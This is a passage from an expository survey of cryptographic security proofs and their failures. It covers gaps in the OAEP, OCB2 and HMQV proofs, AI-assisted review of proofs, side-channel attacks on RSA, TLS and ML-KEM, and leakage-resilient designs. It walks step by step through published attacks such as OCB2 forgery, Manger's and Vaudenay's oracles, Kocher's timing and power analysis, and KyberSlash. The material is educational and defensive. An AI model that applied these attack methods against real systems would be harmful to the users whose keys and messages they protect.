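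### The missing step

The solver in their proof has to answer decryption queries without the private key, so it watches the adversary's hash queries. When the adversary submits a ciphertext, the solver builds the ciphertext that each pair of r and s the adversary has hashed would produce, and looks for a match. If it finds none, it rejects the submitted ciphertext, on the grounds that an adversary who hadn't computed both hashes couldn't have got the zeros right.

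Shoup's *OAEP Reconsidered* pointed out that the adversary can benefit from a hash value it never requested. The challenger computes G(r) when it creates the challenge ciphertext, and the adversary may be able to reuse that value without knowing what it is.

In the example, suppose the adversary knows s = 01101 and t = 101. It flips the third bit of s to get 01001 and finds that H(01001) = 010. It then changes t to 001, so that combining it with the new hash still gives r = 011. The recipient combines G(011) = 11001 with 01001 and gets 10000, which is the message 100 followed by the two required zeros. The adversary flips the third bit back and learns that the original message was 101. It never queried G, so the solver finds no matching pair and rejects a ciphertext that the real recipient would accept.

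The adversary has no such value to reuse before the challenge arrives, so Bellare and Rogaway's argument establishes CCA1 security (security against lunchtime attacks), but not the adaptive security people had attributed to OAEP.

Shoup also explained how the gap had gone unnoticed. In 1994 Bellare and Rogaway proved that OAEP had a property called plaintext awareness, then claimed without proof that this gave security against chosen-ciphertext attacks, without making clear which kind. In 1998 Bellare, Desai and colleagues introduced a stronger version of plaintext awareness and proved that it implied security against adaptive chosen-ciphertext attacks. They called OAEP plaintext-aware but didn't show that it met the stronger version, so the theorems in the two papers, though correct, didn't establish that OAEP was secure against adaptive attacks.

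The adversary in the example knows s and t, so it has already inverted f. To show that the gap mattered, Shoup needed a function that is hard to invert but still allows the attack. He considered one that leaves s readable and scrambles only t, while letting anyone flip chosen bits of t without unscrambling it. This function is hard to invert because t stays hidden, but the adversary can read s and change t as the attack requires.

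Shoup's counterexample to the OAEP proof uses a trapdoor permutation f that is XOR-malleable, meaning that anyone given f(x) can compute f(x ⊕ d) for a chosen d without knowing x. Nobody knows whether a one-way permutation with this weakness exists, although RSA has a similar one, since anyone can multiply an encrypted number by a chosen factor without decrypting it. Shoup proved that such a permutation exists when all parties have access to a certain oracle. A black-box reduction would have to work in that setting too, so none can prove OAEP secure against chosen-ciphertext attacks from the sole assumption that f is hard to invert.

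### The repair

Shoup proposed a modified scheme, OAEP+, which replaces the zeros with a hash of r and the message together. An adversary who alters the message has to compute a new hash that includes r, and the solver sees that query. Shoup gave a complete proof for this version. He had claimed in an earlier draft that a hash of the message alone would also work, but Coron pointed out that it wouldn't.

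*RSA–OAEP is Secure under the RSA Assumption*, by Fujisaki, Okamoto and colleagues, proves the original scheme secure under a stronger assumption, *partial-domain one-wayness*. It requires that nobody can recover even s from f(s, t), let alone both parts. Shoup's artificial function doesn't satisfy this because it reveals s.

The stronger assumption closes the gap because the adversary in the example needed H(01101) to compute the new t. Without that value, it could have kept r unchanged only by luck. An adversary that exploits the gap must therefore hash the s from the challenge ciphertext. The solver sees this query and so recovers the s that it was supposed to be unable to find.

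For RSA the stronger assumption follows from the ordinary one, because anyone who can find s can find the whole root. If N = 1,005,973 and the root is 123456, an algorithm that finds all but the last digit gives 12345. The solver then multiplies the ciphertext by 351^e, which multiplies the root by 351 and makes it 76217 modulo N. The algorithm now gives 7621. If the missing digits are t and u, then 351 × (123450 + t) and 76210 + u are equal modulo N, which simplifies to 351t − u = 2099. The only single digits that satisfy this are t = 6 and u = 7. At realistic sizes, the solver finds the two missing parts with a standard method for two-dimensional lattices.

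This solver needs the adversary to succeed twice, so if the adversary's advantage is ε, the solver finds the root with probability about ε²/4. It also has to test pairs of hash queries, so if the adversary makes 2^60 queries to each hash function, the solver takes more than 2^120 steps. Factoring a 2048-bit modulus takes about 2^112 steps, so the theorem does not rule out such an adversary. Fujisaki and colleagues conclude that people can still trust RSA-OAEP, but that anyone who uses the padding with a different function needs to take more care.

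The guarantee is much better for the public exponent e = 3 because, as Shoup noticed, the solver can use a method of Don Coppersmith's to calculate t once it has s. Coppersmith had regarded his method as a reason not to use e = 3.

None of this work produced an attack on RSA-OAEP. (James Manger's practical attack of 2001 used clues from failed decryptions, which are outside the game.)

### OCB2: a standard that fell

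Koblitz and Menezes advise anyone who learns of an error in a proof to assume that a real attack exists until someone shows otherwise. That would have been the right response for OCB2, a method that both encrypts and authenticates a message. Rogaway published it with a proof in 2004, and ISO made it an international standard in 2009.

In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu reread the security proof of OCB2 for educational purposes and to look for possible improvements. They noticed a small flaw and tried to fix it, since they believed the design was sound. Instead, they found a way to forge messages after seeing a single encryption. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue and Minematsu, 2018) describes the attack and their test of it on the reference code.

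Let E be a block cipher under the secret key, and let ⊕ stand for combining two blocks bit by bit. OCB2 computes a secret mask L by applying E to the nonce, and derives further masks 2L and 4L from it. A full block is 128 bits long. The sender encrypts a message of two full blocks, M₁ and M₂, as

> C₁ = E(M₁ ⊕ 2L) ⊕ 2L and C₂ = M₂ ⊕ E(128 ⊕ 4L),

where 128 is the length of the last block. A message with only one block, M, has no earlier block, so the sender computes

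> C = M ⊕ E(128 ⊕ 2L), with the authentication tag E(M ⊕ 2L ⊕ 4L).

In the longer message, the sender applies the mask 2L both before and after E. In the shorter one, the sender applies it only before. The proof relied on an earlier theorem about masked block ciphers that doesn't allow anyone to use the same mask in both ways. Honest senders never do, because they change the nonce for every message, but an attacker can take a nonce from a long message and attach it to a short forgery:

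1. The attacker obtains the encryption of a two-block message whose first block is the number 128 and whose second block is any known M₂. The first block of the ciphertext is C₁ = E(128 ⊕ 2L) ⊕ 2L. By combining M₂ with C₂, the attacker also gets E(128 ⊕ 4L).
2. The attacker sends the recipient the single block C₁ ⊕ 128 under the same nonce, with E(128 ⊕ 4L) as its tag.
3. The recipient removes E(128 ⊕ 2L), which equals C₁ ⊕ 2L, and is left with the message 128 ⊕ 2L.
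4. To check the tag, the recipient combines this message with 2L ⊕ 4L. The two copies of 2L cancel, so the correct tag is E(128 ⊕ 4L), exactly what the attacker sent.

The recipient accepts a message that nobody wrote. If the attacker also sees the decrypted message, they can work out L and mount stronger attacks.

Inoue and Minematsu's attacks didn't reveal honest users' messages. Two weeks after those attacks went public, Bertram Poettering announced an attack on confidentiality. Three days later, Iwata's *Plaintext Recovery Attack of OCB2* (2018) showed how an attacker with access to encryption and decryption could recover whole messages. ISO then began to remove OCB2 from its standards. The attacks don't affect OCB1 or OCB3.

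### A check that the proof seemed not to need

In 2005 Hugo Krawczyk published HMQV, a variant of the MQV key exchange, with a security proof. He made it faster by omitting MQV's test of public keys, which his proof didn't seem to need. MQV's designers had included that test to stop a known attack. In 2007 Menezes found flaws in the proof and showed that the attack worked on some versions of HMQV.

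The toy group with p = 23 shows what can happen without such a test. The group's eleven members don't include 22. If Eve sends 22 anyway, and Alice raises it to a secret power, the result is 1 if the secret is even and 22 if it is odd. Eve tries both possible keys on Alice's next message and learns whether the secret is even or odd. With a larger p, Eve can send other numbers that reveal the secret's remainder on division by 3, 5, 7 and so on, until she can reconstruct all of it. The attack on HMQV is more elaborate because HMQV mixes long-term secrets with one-time ones, but it exploits the same leak.

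The proof for a method of checking many RSA signatures at once was also invalid, because it assumed without saying so that all the messages were different. The definition of security didn't require this. The verifier multiplies all the signatures together, raises the product to the power e, and checks that the result equals the product of the hashes modulo N. Suppose N = 55 and e = 3, and Alice has signed a message with hash 9, giving the signature 4. To add a message with hash 2 that Alice never signed, a cheat changes Alice's signature to 8 and lists the new message three times, each time with the signature 1. The product of the signatures is 8, and the product of the hashes is 9·2·2·2 = 72. Since 8³ and 72 both equal 17 modulo 55, the verifier accepts.

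### Schemes that survived

GCM, the standard method for protecting web traffic, turned out to have a flawed proof but no serious weakness. It encrypts by applying a block cipher to successive values of a counter, and no two messages under one key should use the same value. GCM puts a 96-bit nonce directly into the counter's starting value but hashes nonces of any other length. David McGrew and John Viega's 2004 proof gives an upper bound on how often two hashed nonces lead to overlapping counters.

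In 2012 Tetsu Iwata, Keisuke Ohashi and Minematsu showed that this limit was wrong because it didn't properly account for carrying. For example, adding 1 to 0110 changes one bit, but adding 1 to 0111 changes all four. Their corrected limit contained an extra factor of about 2^22, or four million, which a later analysis reduced to 32. The problem doesn't arise with 96-bit nonces, which TLS uses.

The proofs for hash-based signatures needed several repairs. The one for XMSS-T, a relative of SPHINCS+, assumed that no output of a certain function comes from exactly one input. Koblitz and Menezes report that Chris Peikert found this almost certainly false. For a random function, about 37 percent of possible outputs come from exactly one input. The SPHINCS+ proof used a different argument, but in 2020 Mikhail Kudinov, Evgeniy Kiktenko and Aleksey Fedorov found a gap in how it handled the one-time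 signatures inside the scheme. In 2022, Andreas Hülsing and Kudinov restored the tight bound with a new proof, without changing the scheme.

Dilithium, a lattice-based signature scheme, uses a version of the Fiat-Shamir method in which the signer discards any attempt whose answer might reveal something about the key and tries again. Several published proofs for schemes of this type mishandled the discarded attempts. Whether the signer discards an attempt depends partly on its hash value, so the hash values of discarded attempts are not evenly distributed, and an adversary can query the same hashes.

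A team discovered this gap in 2023 while trying to write one of the proofs in a form a computer could check. The researchers who wrote that proof confirmed the gap, which had no simple patch. The team wrote a new proof and found that Dilithium's claimed security level still held. Like SPHINCS+, Dilithium is the basis of one of NIST's 2024 standards.

### Why errors survive

Koblitz and Menezes blame these errors on the way cryptographers publish. Most papers go to conferences with fixed deadlines, so authors and reviewers are in a hurry. Authors usually put the proofs in an appendix, which reviewers don't have to read. A researcher gains more from writing a new paper than from spending weeks checking someone else's proof. The volume of work has also grown, from fewer than four papers a week on the main cryptography preprint server in 2002 to about 24 in 2018.

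The people who found the flaws in OCB2 and Dilithium were working through a proof line by line for another purpose, such as studying it or translating it for a computer. A few researchers look for errors deliberately. Koblitz and Menezes single out Mridul Nandi of the Indian Statistical Institute, who with his coauthors found errors in proofs for more than ten schemes. Some of these proofs could be repaired, but two of the schemes, PAE and XLS, turned out to be completely insecure.

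### Proofs that a computer checks

In 2006 Bellare and Rogaway warned that many proofs in cryptography had become "essentially unverifiable". They recommended writing each security game as a short program, so that each step in the proof is a small change to the code that a reader can inspect. They illustrated the method with a proof for triple encryption, in which Peter Gaži and Ueli Maurer found an error in 2009.

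Software can check such steps more reliably than a tired reader. CryptoVerif searches for a suitable sequence of games with some human guidance. With EasyCrypt, a person writes the proof and the program verifies each step. Koblitz and Menezes were unimpressed by an early automated proof for full-domain hash, which took 14,800 lines of code. They said it contained no actual reduction and only formalised an intuitive argument.

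In 2011 Gilles Barthe and colleagues used a forerunner of EasyCrypt to check a proof of OAEP's adaptive security under partial-domain one-wayness, and corrected small mistakes in the published versions. Other teams have since used EasyCrypt to check random-oracle proofs for Dilithium and ML-KEM, and a tight proof for SPHINCS+.

A proof checker might well have caught the error in OCB2, because the proof would have failed without evidence that the scheme obeyed the restriction on masks. HMQV's missing test is harder to catch. If the formal description of the protocol declares that every received value belongs to the group, the program won't check whether the protocol tests for this. A checker confirms that a conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions it receives, but it can't confirm that they match the real protocol. For example, it would have accepted a proof that modeled Bluetooth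 pairing as hashing both coordinates, although the real protocol hashed only one.

Researchers had analysed TLS 1.3 by hand and with automated tools, including the option in which two parties start from a key they already share. In 2019 Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron found an attack on that option, based on the same trick that let Eve get Bob to answer his own challenge. When Alice tries to connect to Bob, an attacker sends her messages back to her, and her own server software answers correctly, so she believes she has reached Bob. The earlier analyses didn't cover the case in which one party uses the same key as both client and server.

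Computer-checked proofs can also omit things that matter to users. The proof for a verified TLS 1.2 implementation of about 5,000 lines didn't cover timing attacks or give numerical bounds. And a proof checker can't determine whether a hardness assumption is true.

### Errors found with AI

AI systems can review a proof without anyone first translating it into a formal language. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw that one of Google's models found in a preprint by Ziyi Guan and Eylon Yogev. The preprint claimed a breakthrough, a general-purpose SNARG based only on the hardness of learning with errors.

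Guan and Yogev's construction uses random choices to turn a long proof into a short digest. Their definition required that any two valid proofs that agree on a certain part have the same digest for every random choice. The construction guaranteed this only for nearly all choices. An honest user who chooses at random would almost never notice the difference, but a cheater could search for one of the rare bad choices and use it to get a false statement accepted. The security argument failed because it relied on the stronger property.

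The Google researchers had the model review the proof, criticise its own findings, revise the review, and criticise it again before producing a final version. They did this because simply asking a model to check a proof tends to produce superficial reviews or invented errors. Two outside cryptographers, Aayush Jain and Zhengzhong Jin, examined the result and confirmed that the flaw was fatal to the main theorem. They also noted that the model had flagged other, less relevant issues. Guan and Yogev then acknowledged the error.

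Mohnblatt (2026), in *When LLM Review Cryptography Papers*, a post for the security company zkSecurity, adds that Guan announced the bug within days of the paper's celebrated release, and that she and Yogev withdrew the main claim but saved other parts of the work. The case is strong evidence that a model can find a subtle error that people missed, but it doesn't show how often models do so, because Woodruff and colleagues present it as a single selected case. An author would also struggle to tell the real flaw from the false alarms without experts such as Jain and Jin.

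A more recent example is less well confirmed, because it rests on the account of the researcher who reported it. In August 2026 the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik examined a newly published homomorphic encryption scheme with a review workflow he had been developing, and reported a failure the same day. The scheme hides its secrets with random noise, as CKKS does, but its encoding makes the noise vanish for some of the noise distributions the paper allows, so equations that should have been noisy become exact.

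The most publicised AI result in cryptography that summer was an attack on HAWK, an experimental lattice-based signature scheme, and involved no claim of an error in a proof. According to Leiden University (2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude had helped discover the attack. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says the team wanted to explore a completely new direction, and that HAWK succeeded in getting people to test the idea seriously.

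## Side channels: attacks outside the game

A system can also fail while its security proof is correct. In 2001, the year Fujisaki and colleagues first presented their repaired proof for RSA-OAEP, Manger's *A Chosen Ciphertext Attack on RSA Optimal Asymmetric Encryption Padding (OAEP)* showed how to read RSA-OAEP messages without the private key. The two results don't conflict because they assume different adversaries. In the game, the adversary submits a ciphertext and gets back either a message or a rejection. Manger's attacker also learns why the recipient rejected the ciphertext, so the theorem doesn't cover that attacker.

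Cryptographers call such a source of information a *side channel*. It may be the time a device takes, the power it draws, the radio waves it gives off or the wording of its error messages.

### Timing

To decrypt with RSA, a device raises the ciphertext y to a secret power. For the toy key with N = 55 and e = 3, that power can be 27, or 11011 in binary. A common method starts with y for the first 1 and then works through the remaining digits from left to right:

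| Digit | Work | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Square, then multiply by y | y³ |
| 0 | Square | y⁶ |
| 1 | Square, then multiply by y | y¹³ |
| 1 | Square, then multiply by y | y²⁷ |

Each 1 costs an extra multiplication, so the total time suggests how many 1s the key contains, but not where they are.

*Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (Kocher, 1996) showed how to find the positions too, using the fact that some numbers take slightly longer to multiply than others. Suppose the attacker has recorded many ciphertexts and their decryption times, and already knows that the key begins with 11. If the third digit is 1, the device multiplied y⁶ by y. The attacker estimates how long that multiplication took for each recorded ciphertext y and subtracts the estimate from the total time. If the digit is 1, this removes a source of variation, so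 the remaining times vary less. If it is 0, the attacker has subtracted something unrelated, so they vary more. The attacker then uses the same recordings to find the next digit. After a wrong guess, no later guess reduces the variation, so the attacker notices the mistake and goes back.

Kocher tested this on a 120-MHz PC, where one multiplication took about 1,168 microseconds and typically varied by 12 microseconds. With 250 timings, the correct guess left a smaller spread than the wrong one in 2,168 of 2,450 trials.

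Random delays don't help much, because the attacker can average them out over more measurements. Kocher preferred *blinding*, which hides the number the device is working on. To decrypt 13 with the toy key, the device picks a random number, say 2, and multiplies 13 by 2³ to get 49 modulo 55. It decrypts 49 to 14 and divides by 2, which gives the right answer, 7. An attacker who knows only 13 can't predict the multiplications.

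### Power

A chip's power consumption depends slightly on the data it handles. In 1999 Kocher, Jaffe and Jun, in *Differential Power Analysis*, recorded it by putting a small resistor in the supply line, and noted that suitable sampling equipment cost less than $400. A single recording, or trace, can reveal the sequence of squarings and multiplications, but noise usually hides the effect of one bit. Their method recovers that effect by averaging. Against DES, an older US standard cipher, it works as follows:

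1. The attacker records the power traces and ciphertexts of many encryptions.
2. They guess six bits of the key. From the guess and each ciphertext, they calculate one bit that the chip must have handled during the last round if the guess is right.
3. They sort the traces into two piles, according to whether this bit is 0 or 1.
4. They average each pile and subtract one average from the other.

If the guess is wrong, the calculated bit matches the real one only about half the time, so the piles are essentially random and the difference is close to zero throughout. If the guess is right, the difference has a spike at the moment when the chip handled the bit. Suppose a 1 draws one unit more power than a 0 and the noise in each trace is typically 10 units. With 5,000 traces in each pile, the noise in the difference falls to about 0.2 units, which is small enough for the one-unit spike to be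 visible.

Each six-bit block of the key has 64 possible values, and a DES round uses eight blocks, so 512 guesses yield 48 of the 56 key bits. The attacker can find the other eight by trying all 256 possibilities. Kocher and colleagues got clear spikes from 1,000 traces, and they had extracted keys from almost 50 products. Shielding and added noise increase the number of traces an attacker needs but can't eliminate the signal.

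### One bit about an error

Manger's attack needs no measuring equipment if the recipient sends different error messages for different failures. RSA works on numbers below N, so the standard makes the padded OAEP string one byte shorter than N, which keeps every properly padded message below some limit B. The recipient decrypts, checks that the result is below B, and only then removes the padding and checks the message's integrity. Anyone who can tell which check failed learns whether the decrypted number is below B.

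As in Bleichenbacher's attack, the attacker can alter the ciphertext of m to get the ciphertext of any multiple of m. Suppose N = 9991, B = 1000 and m = 345. The attacker learns that 2m is below 1000 and 4m isn't, so m is between 250 and 499. They then try 22m, 24m and so on until the remainder after division by N is below 1000. This first happens with 30m, which is 10350 and leaves 359. That success and the earlier failures narrow m to between 334 and 356. Next, 90m leaves 1077, which is too large, so m is between 345 and 356. Each further query roughly halves the remaining range.

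For a 1024-bit key the attack takes about 1,100 queries, compared with Bleichenbacher's million. It recovers the message but not the private key.

The standard did tell programmers to return the same error message for both failures. Manger pointed out that one misspelled word would be enough to distinguish them, and that system logs might record the difference. Timing could also reveal which check had failed. The recipient has to hash a parameter string that the sender may choose, and many programs would do this only after the first check succeeded. With a 10-megabyte string, the delay would be long enough for an attacker to time with a wristwatch.

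The check against B exists because the standard has to convert between byte strings and numbers below N. The scheme that Fujisaki and colleagues analysed has no such check.

### TLS: a proof without the padding

Early versions of TLS computed a MAC on each message, appended it, added padding to fill the last block, and encrypted everything with cipher-block chaining (CBC). In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk proved that computing a MAC and then encrypting with CBC is secure and assured users that current implementations were safe, but Koblitz and Menezes note that his model omitted the padding.

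In TLS, the last byte of the padding gives the number of padding bytes before it, and every padding byte must have that value. A message may therefore end in 0, in 1 1 or in 2 2 2. The recipient decrypts a block by applying the block cipher in reverse and XORing the result with the previous ciphertext block. An attacker who flips a bit in that previous block flips the same bit in the decrypted block.

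Serge Vaudenay showed in 2002 how to exploit this. The attacker places the block they want to read at the end of a message and tries all 256 possible changes to the last byte of the block before it. One of these changes turns the last byte of the message into 0, which is valid padding. The recipient then checks the MAC, which fails. If the attacker can tell this failure from a padding failure, they know which change produced the 0 and can work out the original byte. Occasionally another valid ending, such as 1 1, appears by chance, and a further query rules it out. The attacker then sets the last byte to 1, finds the change that makes the byte before it 1 as well, and continues through the block in the same way. A 16-byte block takes at most about 4,096 attempts.

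Vaudenay and three colleagues applied the attack to TLS in 2003. They could tell the two failures apart by timing, because a recipient that found bad padding didn't compute the MAC.

Krawczyk's theorem didn't apply to this format. Without padding, the recipient can reject a message only because its MAC is wrong. The deployed protocol could also reject a message for invalid padding, which it checked before the MAC.

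The TLS 1.1 specification, published in 2006, instructed recipients to treat badly padded messages as if they had no padding and to check the MAC anyway. These messages took slightly longer to process because no padding was removed, but the designers thought the difference too small to exploit. In 2011 Paterson, Ristenpart and Shrimpton proved the TLS 1.1 method secure in a model that included padding. They warned that the proof might not apply if the recipient's behaviour revealed why decryption had failed. In 2013 AlFardan and Paterson exploited the timing difference in an attack known as Lucky Thirteen.

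Koblitz and Menezes see a repeating cycle in which someone proves a simplified protocol secure, an attack uses a detail that the proof left out, and designers revise the protocol and the proof. Their account fits the history, but Krawczyk's proof was more at fault than the 2011 one. He vouched for implementations that his model didn't describe, while the 2011 paper stated the condition that the software later failed to meet. TLS 1.3 dropped cipher-block chaining.

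### Constant-time programming

The standard defence against timing attacks is *constant-time* code, whose running time doesn't depend on any secret. A simple program for checking a 16-byte MAC tag compares it with the correct tag byte by byte and stops at the first difference. An attacker who can measure when it stops can find the tag one byte at a time, in at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 attempts. A constant-time version always compares all 16 bytes before returning a result.

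More generally, secrets must not determine which instructions the program runs next or which memory addresses it reads, since recently used data loads faster. Nor can secrets be inputs to instructions whose duration depends on their inputs. Programmers can enforce the first two rules in source code, but the third depends on the compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, and on the processor.

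### KyberSlash

The new standard ML-KEM, formerly called Kyber, shows how hard the third rule is to follow. Its IND-CCA security comes from a check during decryption. The recipient decrypts the ciphertext, encrypts the result again, and compares the new ciphertext with the one received. If they differ, the recipient outputs a useless, random-looking key. In the game, the adversary therefore learns nothing from an altered ciphertext. But a real device must decrypt that ciphertext before rejecting it, and a side channel may reveal something about the result.

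One bit of that result is useful to an attacker because the secret key consists of small numbers, from −3 to 3 in the smallest version. The attacker can build a ciphertext for which one bit of the decrypted message depends on a single secret number, s. For example, the device might compute 1040 − 247s and output 1 if the answer lies between about 832 and 2,497, which happens exactly when s is 0 or less. With 150 in place of 247, it outputs 1 exactly when s is 1 or less. The attacker can determine s with a few such ciphertexts, then repeat the process for the rest of the key.

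*KyberSlash* (Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2025) found that the official reference code leaked such bits through timing. Its programmers had avoided secret-dependent branches and memory addresses, but the code divided secret values by 3329. Compilers usually replace division by a fixed number with multiplication, which is faster. But when set to make the program as small as possible, a common compiler used the processor's division instruction, which takes longer for some inputs than for others.

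An attack on one of these divisions recovered the key in all ten trials on a Raspberry Pi 2, within two to four hours each. An attack on another division succeeded in all ten trials on a small Cortex-M4 processor within four minutes. Maintainers soon patched the affected libraries. Bernstein and colleagues also adapted a testing tool to flag variable-time instructions that use secret data, and ran it on more than 1,000 cryptographic implementations.

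Some timing differences come from the processor itself. Many processors change their clock speed with power consumption, so data that takes more power to process can also change the running time. Apple's M-series chips may load data in advance when a value in memory resembles an address. The GoFetch attack used this feature to learn whether an altered ML-KEM ciphertext had decrypted to the expected message. *Unlocking the True Potential of Decryption Failure Oracles* (Guo, Nabokov and Johansson, 2026) cut the number of measurements GoFetch needs by more than a factor of ten. In simulations where 5 percent of the one-bit answers were wrong, its method recovered an ML-KEM-768 key with 2,950 queries, compared with a theoretical minimum of 2,186 at that error rate.

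### Power attacks on ML-KEM

The patch for KyberSlash replaced the division with a multiplication, which removed the timing difference but left a difference in power consumption. In *Simple Power Analysis assisted Chosen Cipher-Text Attack on ML-KEM*, Berzati, Calle Viera and colleagues exploited a step in which the new code doubles a number and adds 1665. This step turns −100, which decodes to 0, into 1465, and −1000, which decodes to 1, into −335. Computers store negative numbers close to zero mostly as 1s, so in 32 bits 1465 contains seven 1s and −335 contains 27. The chip's power consumption reflects that difference.

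Berzati and colleagues recovered the key in about 30 seconds. Processing the numbers in a random order lengthened the attack to about three hours but didn't stop it. They acknowledge that the reference code was meant to resist only timing attacks, and they propose a small change that reduces the leak without slowing the code.

Other researchers have attacked the step where the device multiplies the secret key by part of the ciphertext. The revised version of Nkotto's (2025) attack first learns the signal's characteristics from training measurements, then needs at most 40 traces. Ledger Donjon's *Non-Profiled Deep Learning Side-Channel Attacks on ML-KEM* describes a neural network that recovers the key from electromagnetic signals without a second device to train on.

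The main defence is *masking*, which splits each secret value into random shares. No single share reveals the value, so an attacker has to combine measurements of several. *The Price of Peeking* (2026) notes that one masked implementation, which earlier researchers had attacked, handles its shares one after another. *Full Secret Key Recovery of First-order Masked Crystals-Kyber implementation* (Ben El Haj Soulami, Connan and Duquesne, 2026) reports recovering the whole key from a masked version, but only in simulation.

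Most of these power attacks require a probe near the chip, so they matter for payment cards and hardware wallets, which thieves can take away and measure. Timing attacks are the more likely danger for a server in a guarded building.

### When a defence helps another attack

One fix for the square-and-multiply leak is to multiply at every digit and discard the result when the digit is 0. Koblitz and Menezes point out that these dummy multiplications help an attacker who can cause *faults*, for example by briefly disturbing the power supply. The attacker disrupts one multiplication. If the output is still correct, that multiplication was a dummy and the digit is 0.

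A fault can also reveal an entire key at once, as Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton showed in the 1990s. To save time, many devices compute an RSA signature separately modulo each of the two secret primes and then combine the results. With N = 55 and e = 3, the correct signature on 13 is 7. If a fault affects only the calculation modulo 11, the device might output 52 instead. An attacker can cube 52 modulo 55 to get 28, then subtract 13 to get 15, which shares the factor 5 with 55, so one faulty signature is enough to factor N. A device can prevent this by verifying each signature before releasing it.

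ML-KEM's comparison step is another possible target. If a fault makes the device skip it, the device accepts altered ciphertexts, and the attacker regains the access that the comparison was meant to deny. The comparison can also leak information through power and electromagnetic signals. *Exploring Side-Channel Protections in Hardware Implementations of PQC ML-KEM Verification* (2026) tested the comparison on a programmable chip, without protections and with protections of different strengths, and concluded that ML-KEM needs more robust ones.

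## Leakage-resilient cryptography: side channels inside the proof

Blinding, constant-time code and fault checks each stop one kind of attack, so a designer has to know about an attack before defending against it. In 2003, Ishai, Sahai and Wagner's *Private Circuits* called this a "risk of the unknown" and proposed making the leak part of the security game. The designer then has to predict how much information escapes, but doesn't have to predict how it escapes.

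In a leakage game, the adversary can also submit a *leakage function*, a program of its choice. The challenger runs it on the secret state and returns the output. The function might return the first ten bits of the key, or count the key's 1s, which is roughly what a power measurement reveals.

Without some limit on leakage, the adversary always wins, because it can submit a function that outputs the whole key. Once the adversary has the challenge ciphertext, even one bit of leakage is too much, because a function could decrypt the ciphertext and return a bit identifying which message it contains. Games for encryption therefore usually stop the leakage before the challenge. Otherwise, the models differ mainly in the limit they set.

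### Probed wires and masking

Ishai and colleagues limit the number of wires the adversary can read at once. Their adversary resembles someone who places metal needles on a chip. In each clock cycle it chooses up to t wires and learns the bits they carry, and it can move the needles only between cycles. Ishai and colleagues consider this limit realistic because equipment with five needles costs considerably more than equipment with one.

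The defence is masking, which splits each secret bit into random shares. To split a bit b into three shares, the device picks b₁ and b₂ uniformly at random and sets b₃ = b ⊕ b₁ ⊕ b₂. For example, if b = 1, b₁ = 0 and b₂ = 1, then b₃ = 0. An attacker who reads only b₂ and b₃ learns nothing about b, because b₁ is equally likely to be 0, which would make b = 1, or 1, which would make b = 0. The same holds for any incomplete set of shares.

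The device must also compute with the shares without ever putting them back together. To flip a bit, it flips one share. To XOR two bits, it XORs their shares position by position. AND takes more work. With two shares per bit,

> a AND b = a₁b₁ ⊕ a₁b₂ ⊕ a₂b₁ ⊕ a₂b₂,

so the result depends on products of shares from different positions. The device tosses another coin, z, and computes the two shares of the result as

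> c₁ = a₁b₁ ⊕ z and c₂ = a₂b₂ ⊕ ((z ⊕ a₁b₂) ⊕ a₂b₁).

Suppose a and b are both 1, with shares (0, 1) and (1, 0), and z is 1. Then c₁ is 1 and c₂ is 0, and their XOR is 1, as it should be.

The brackets matter because they make the device add z first, so each intermediate sum looks like a random bit. If the device computed a₁b₂ ⊕ a₂b₁ first, the wire holding that result would always carry 0 when a and b are both 0, so a probe that read a 1 there would reveal that at least one of them is 1.

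To prove the method secure, Ishai and colleagues show that someone who doesn't know the secrets could produce everything the needles read by tossing coins. One wire can depend on two share positions, as a₁b₂ does, so t needles involve at most 2t positions. With 2t + 1 shares, at least one position is always missing, and the others are just random bits. Two shares aren't always enough against one needle. If a circuit ANDs a bit with itself and uses the same shares for both inputs, the wire for a₁b₂ carries a₁a₂. A needle that reads 1 there shows that both shares are 1, so the bit is 0. (Ishai and colleagues mention a modified circuit that needs only t + 1 shares.)

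Masking makes a circuit larger by a factor of about t². The device must also choose new shares for its stored secrets in every clock cycle, or an attacker could move one probe from share to share and read them all. Another method from the same 2003 paper hides each value at a random position among many wires. Coron and Spignoli, in *Secure Wire Shuffling in the Probing Model*, reduced its overhead to a factor proportional to t, but on AES it is more efficient than masking only at about 6,000 probes or more.

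The model fits needles better than power measurements, which pick up a little information from every wire at once.

### Leaks from computation and from memory

In 2004 Micali and Reyzin, in *Physically Observable Cryptography*, proposed a more general model in which only computation leaks information, so data leaks nothing while the device isn't using it. At each step the adversary may learn any function of the data in use, as long as the function's output is within a length limit.

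Designers can use this rule by dividing the key into two parts. While the device uses one part, the other stays hidden, and the device can later use the hidden part to refresh the exposed one. Dziembowski and Pietrzak built a stream cipher this way. Its security proof limits the leakage at each step but not the total over the cipher's lifetime.

Cold-boot attacks break the rule that only computation leaks information, because they work on a machine that is switched off. Ordinary memory chips keep their contents for a short time after the power goes off, and Halderman and colleagues showed that an attacker could read a large part of a key from them. Akavia, Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan, in *Simultaneous Hardcore Bits and Cryptography Against Memory Attacks*, note that half the bits of an RSA key, stored in the usual way, are enough to break the system.

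Their own model, from 2009, lets the leakage function read the whole key but limits the total length of its output. They found that Regev's encryption scheme, based on learning with errors (LWE), already tolerates such leakage without longer keys. If the adversary chooses its function before seeing the public key, the scheme stays secure even when all but a small part of the secret key leaks. If the adversary chooses afterwards, the scheme tolerates the leakage of only a fraction of the key, and that fraction slowly shrinks as keys get longer.

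The proof uses the structure of the LWE public key, which contains a matrix A and the noisy products As + x, where s is the secret list and x is the noise. If A is the product of two matrices, B and C, where C condenses s into a shorter list, then the noisy products are B(Cs) + x. When the leak is short enough, s remains so uncertain that Cs still looks completely random to the adversary, who therefore faces an ordinary LWE problem with the shorter secret Cs. Tolerating more leakage requires a shorter Cs, and so a stronger assumption that the problem is hard.

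Later constructions didn't depend on LWE. *Leakage-Resilient Cryptography from Minimal Assumptions* (Hazay, López-Alt and colleagues, 2014) showed how to build leakage-resilient public-key encryption from any ordinary public-key encryption scheme.

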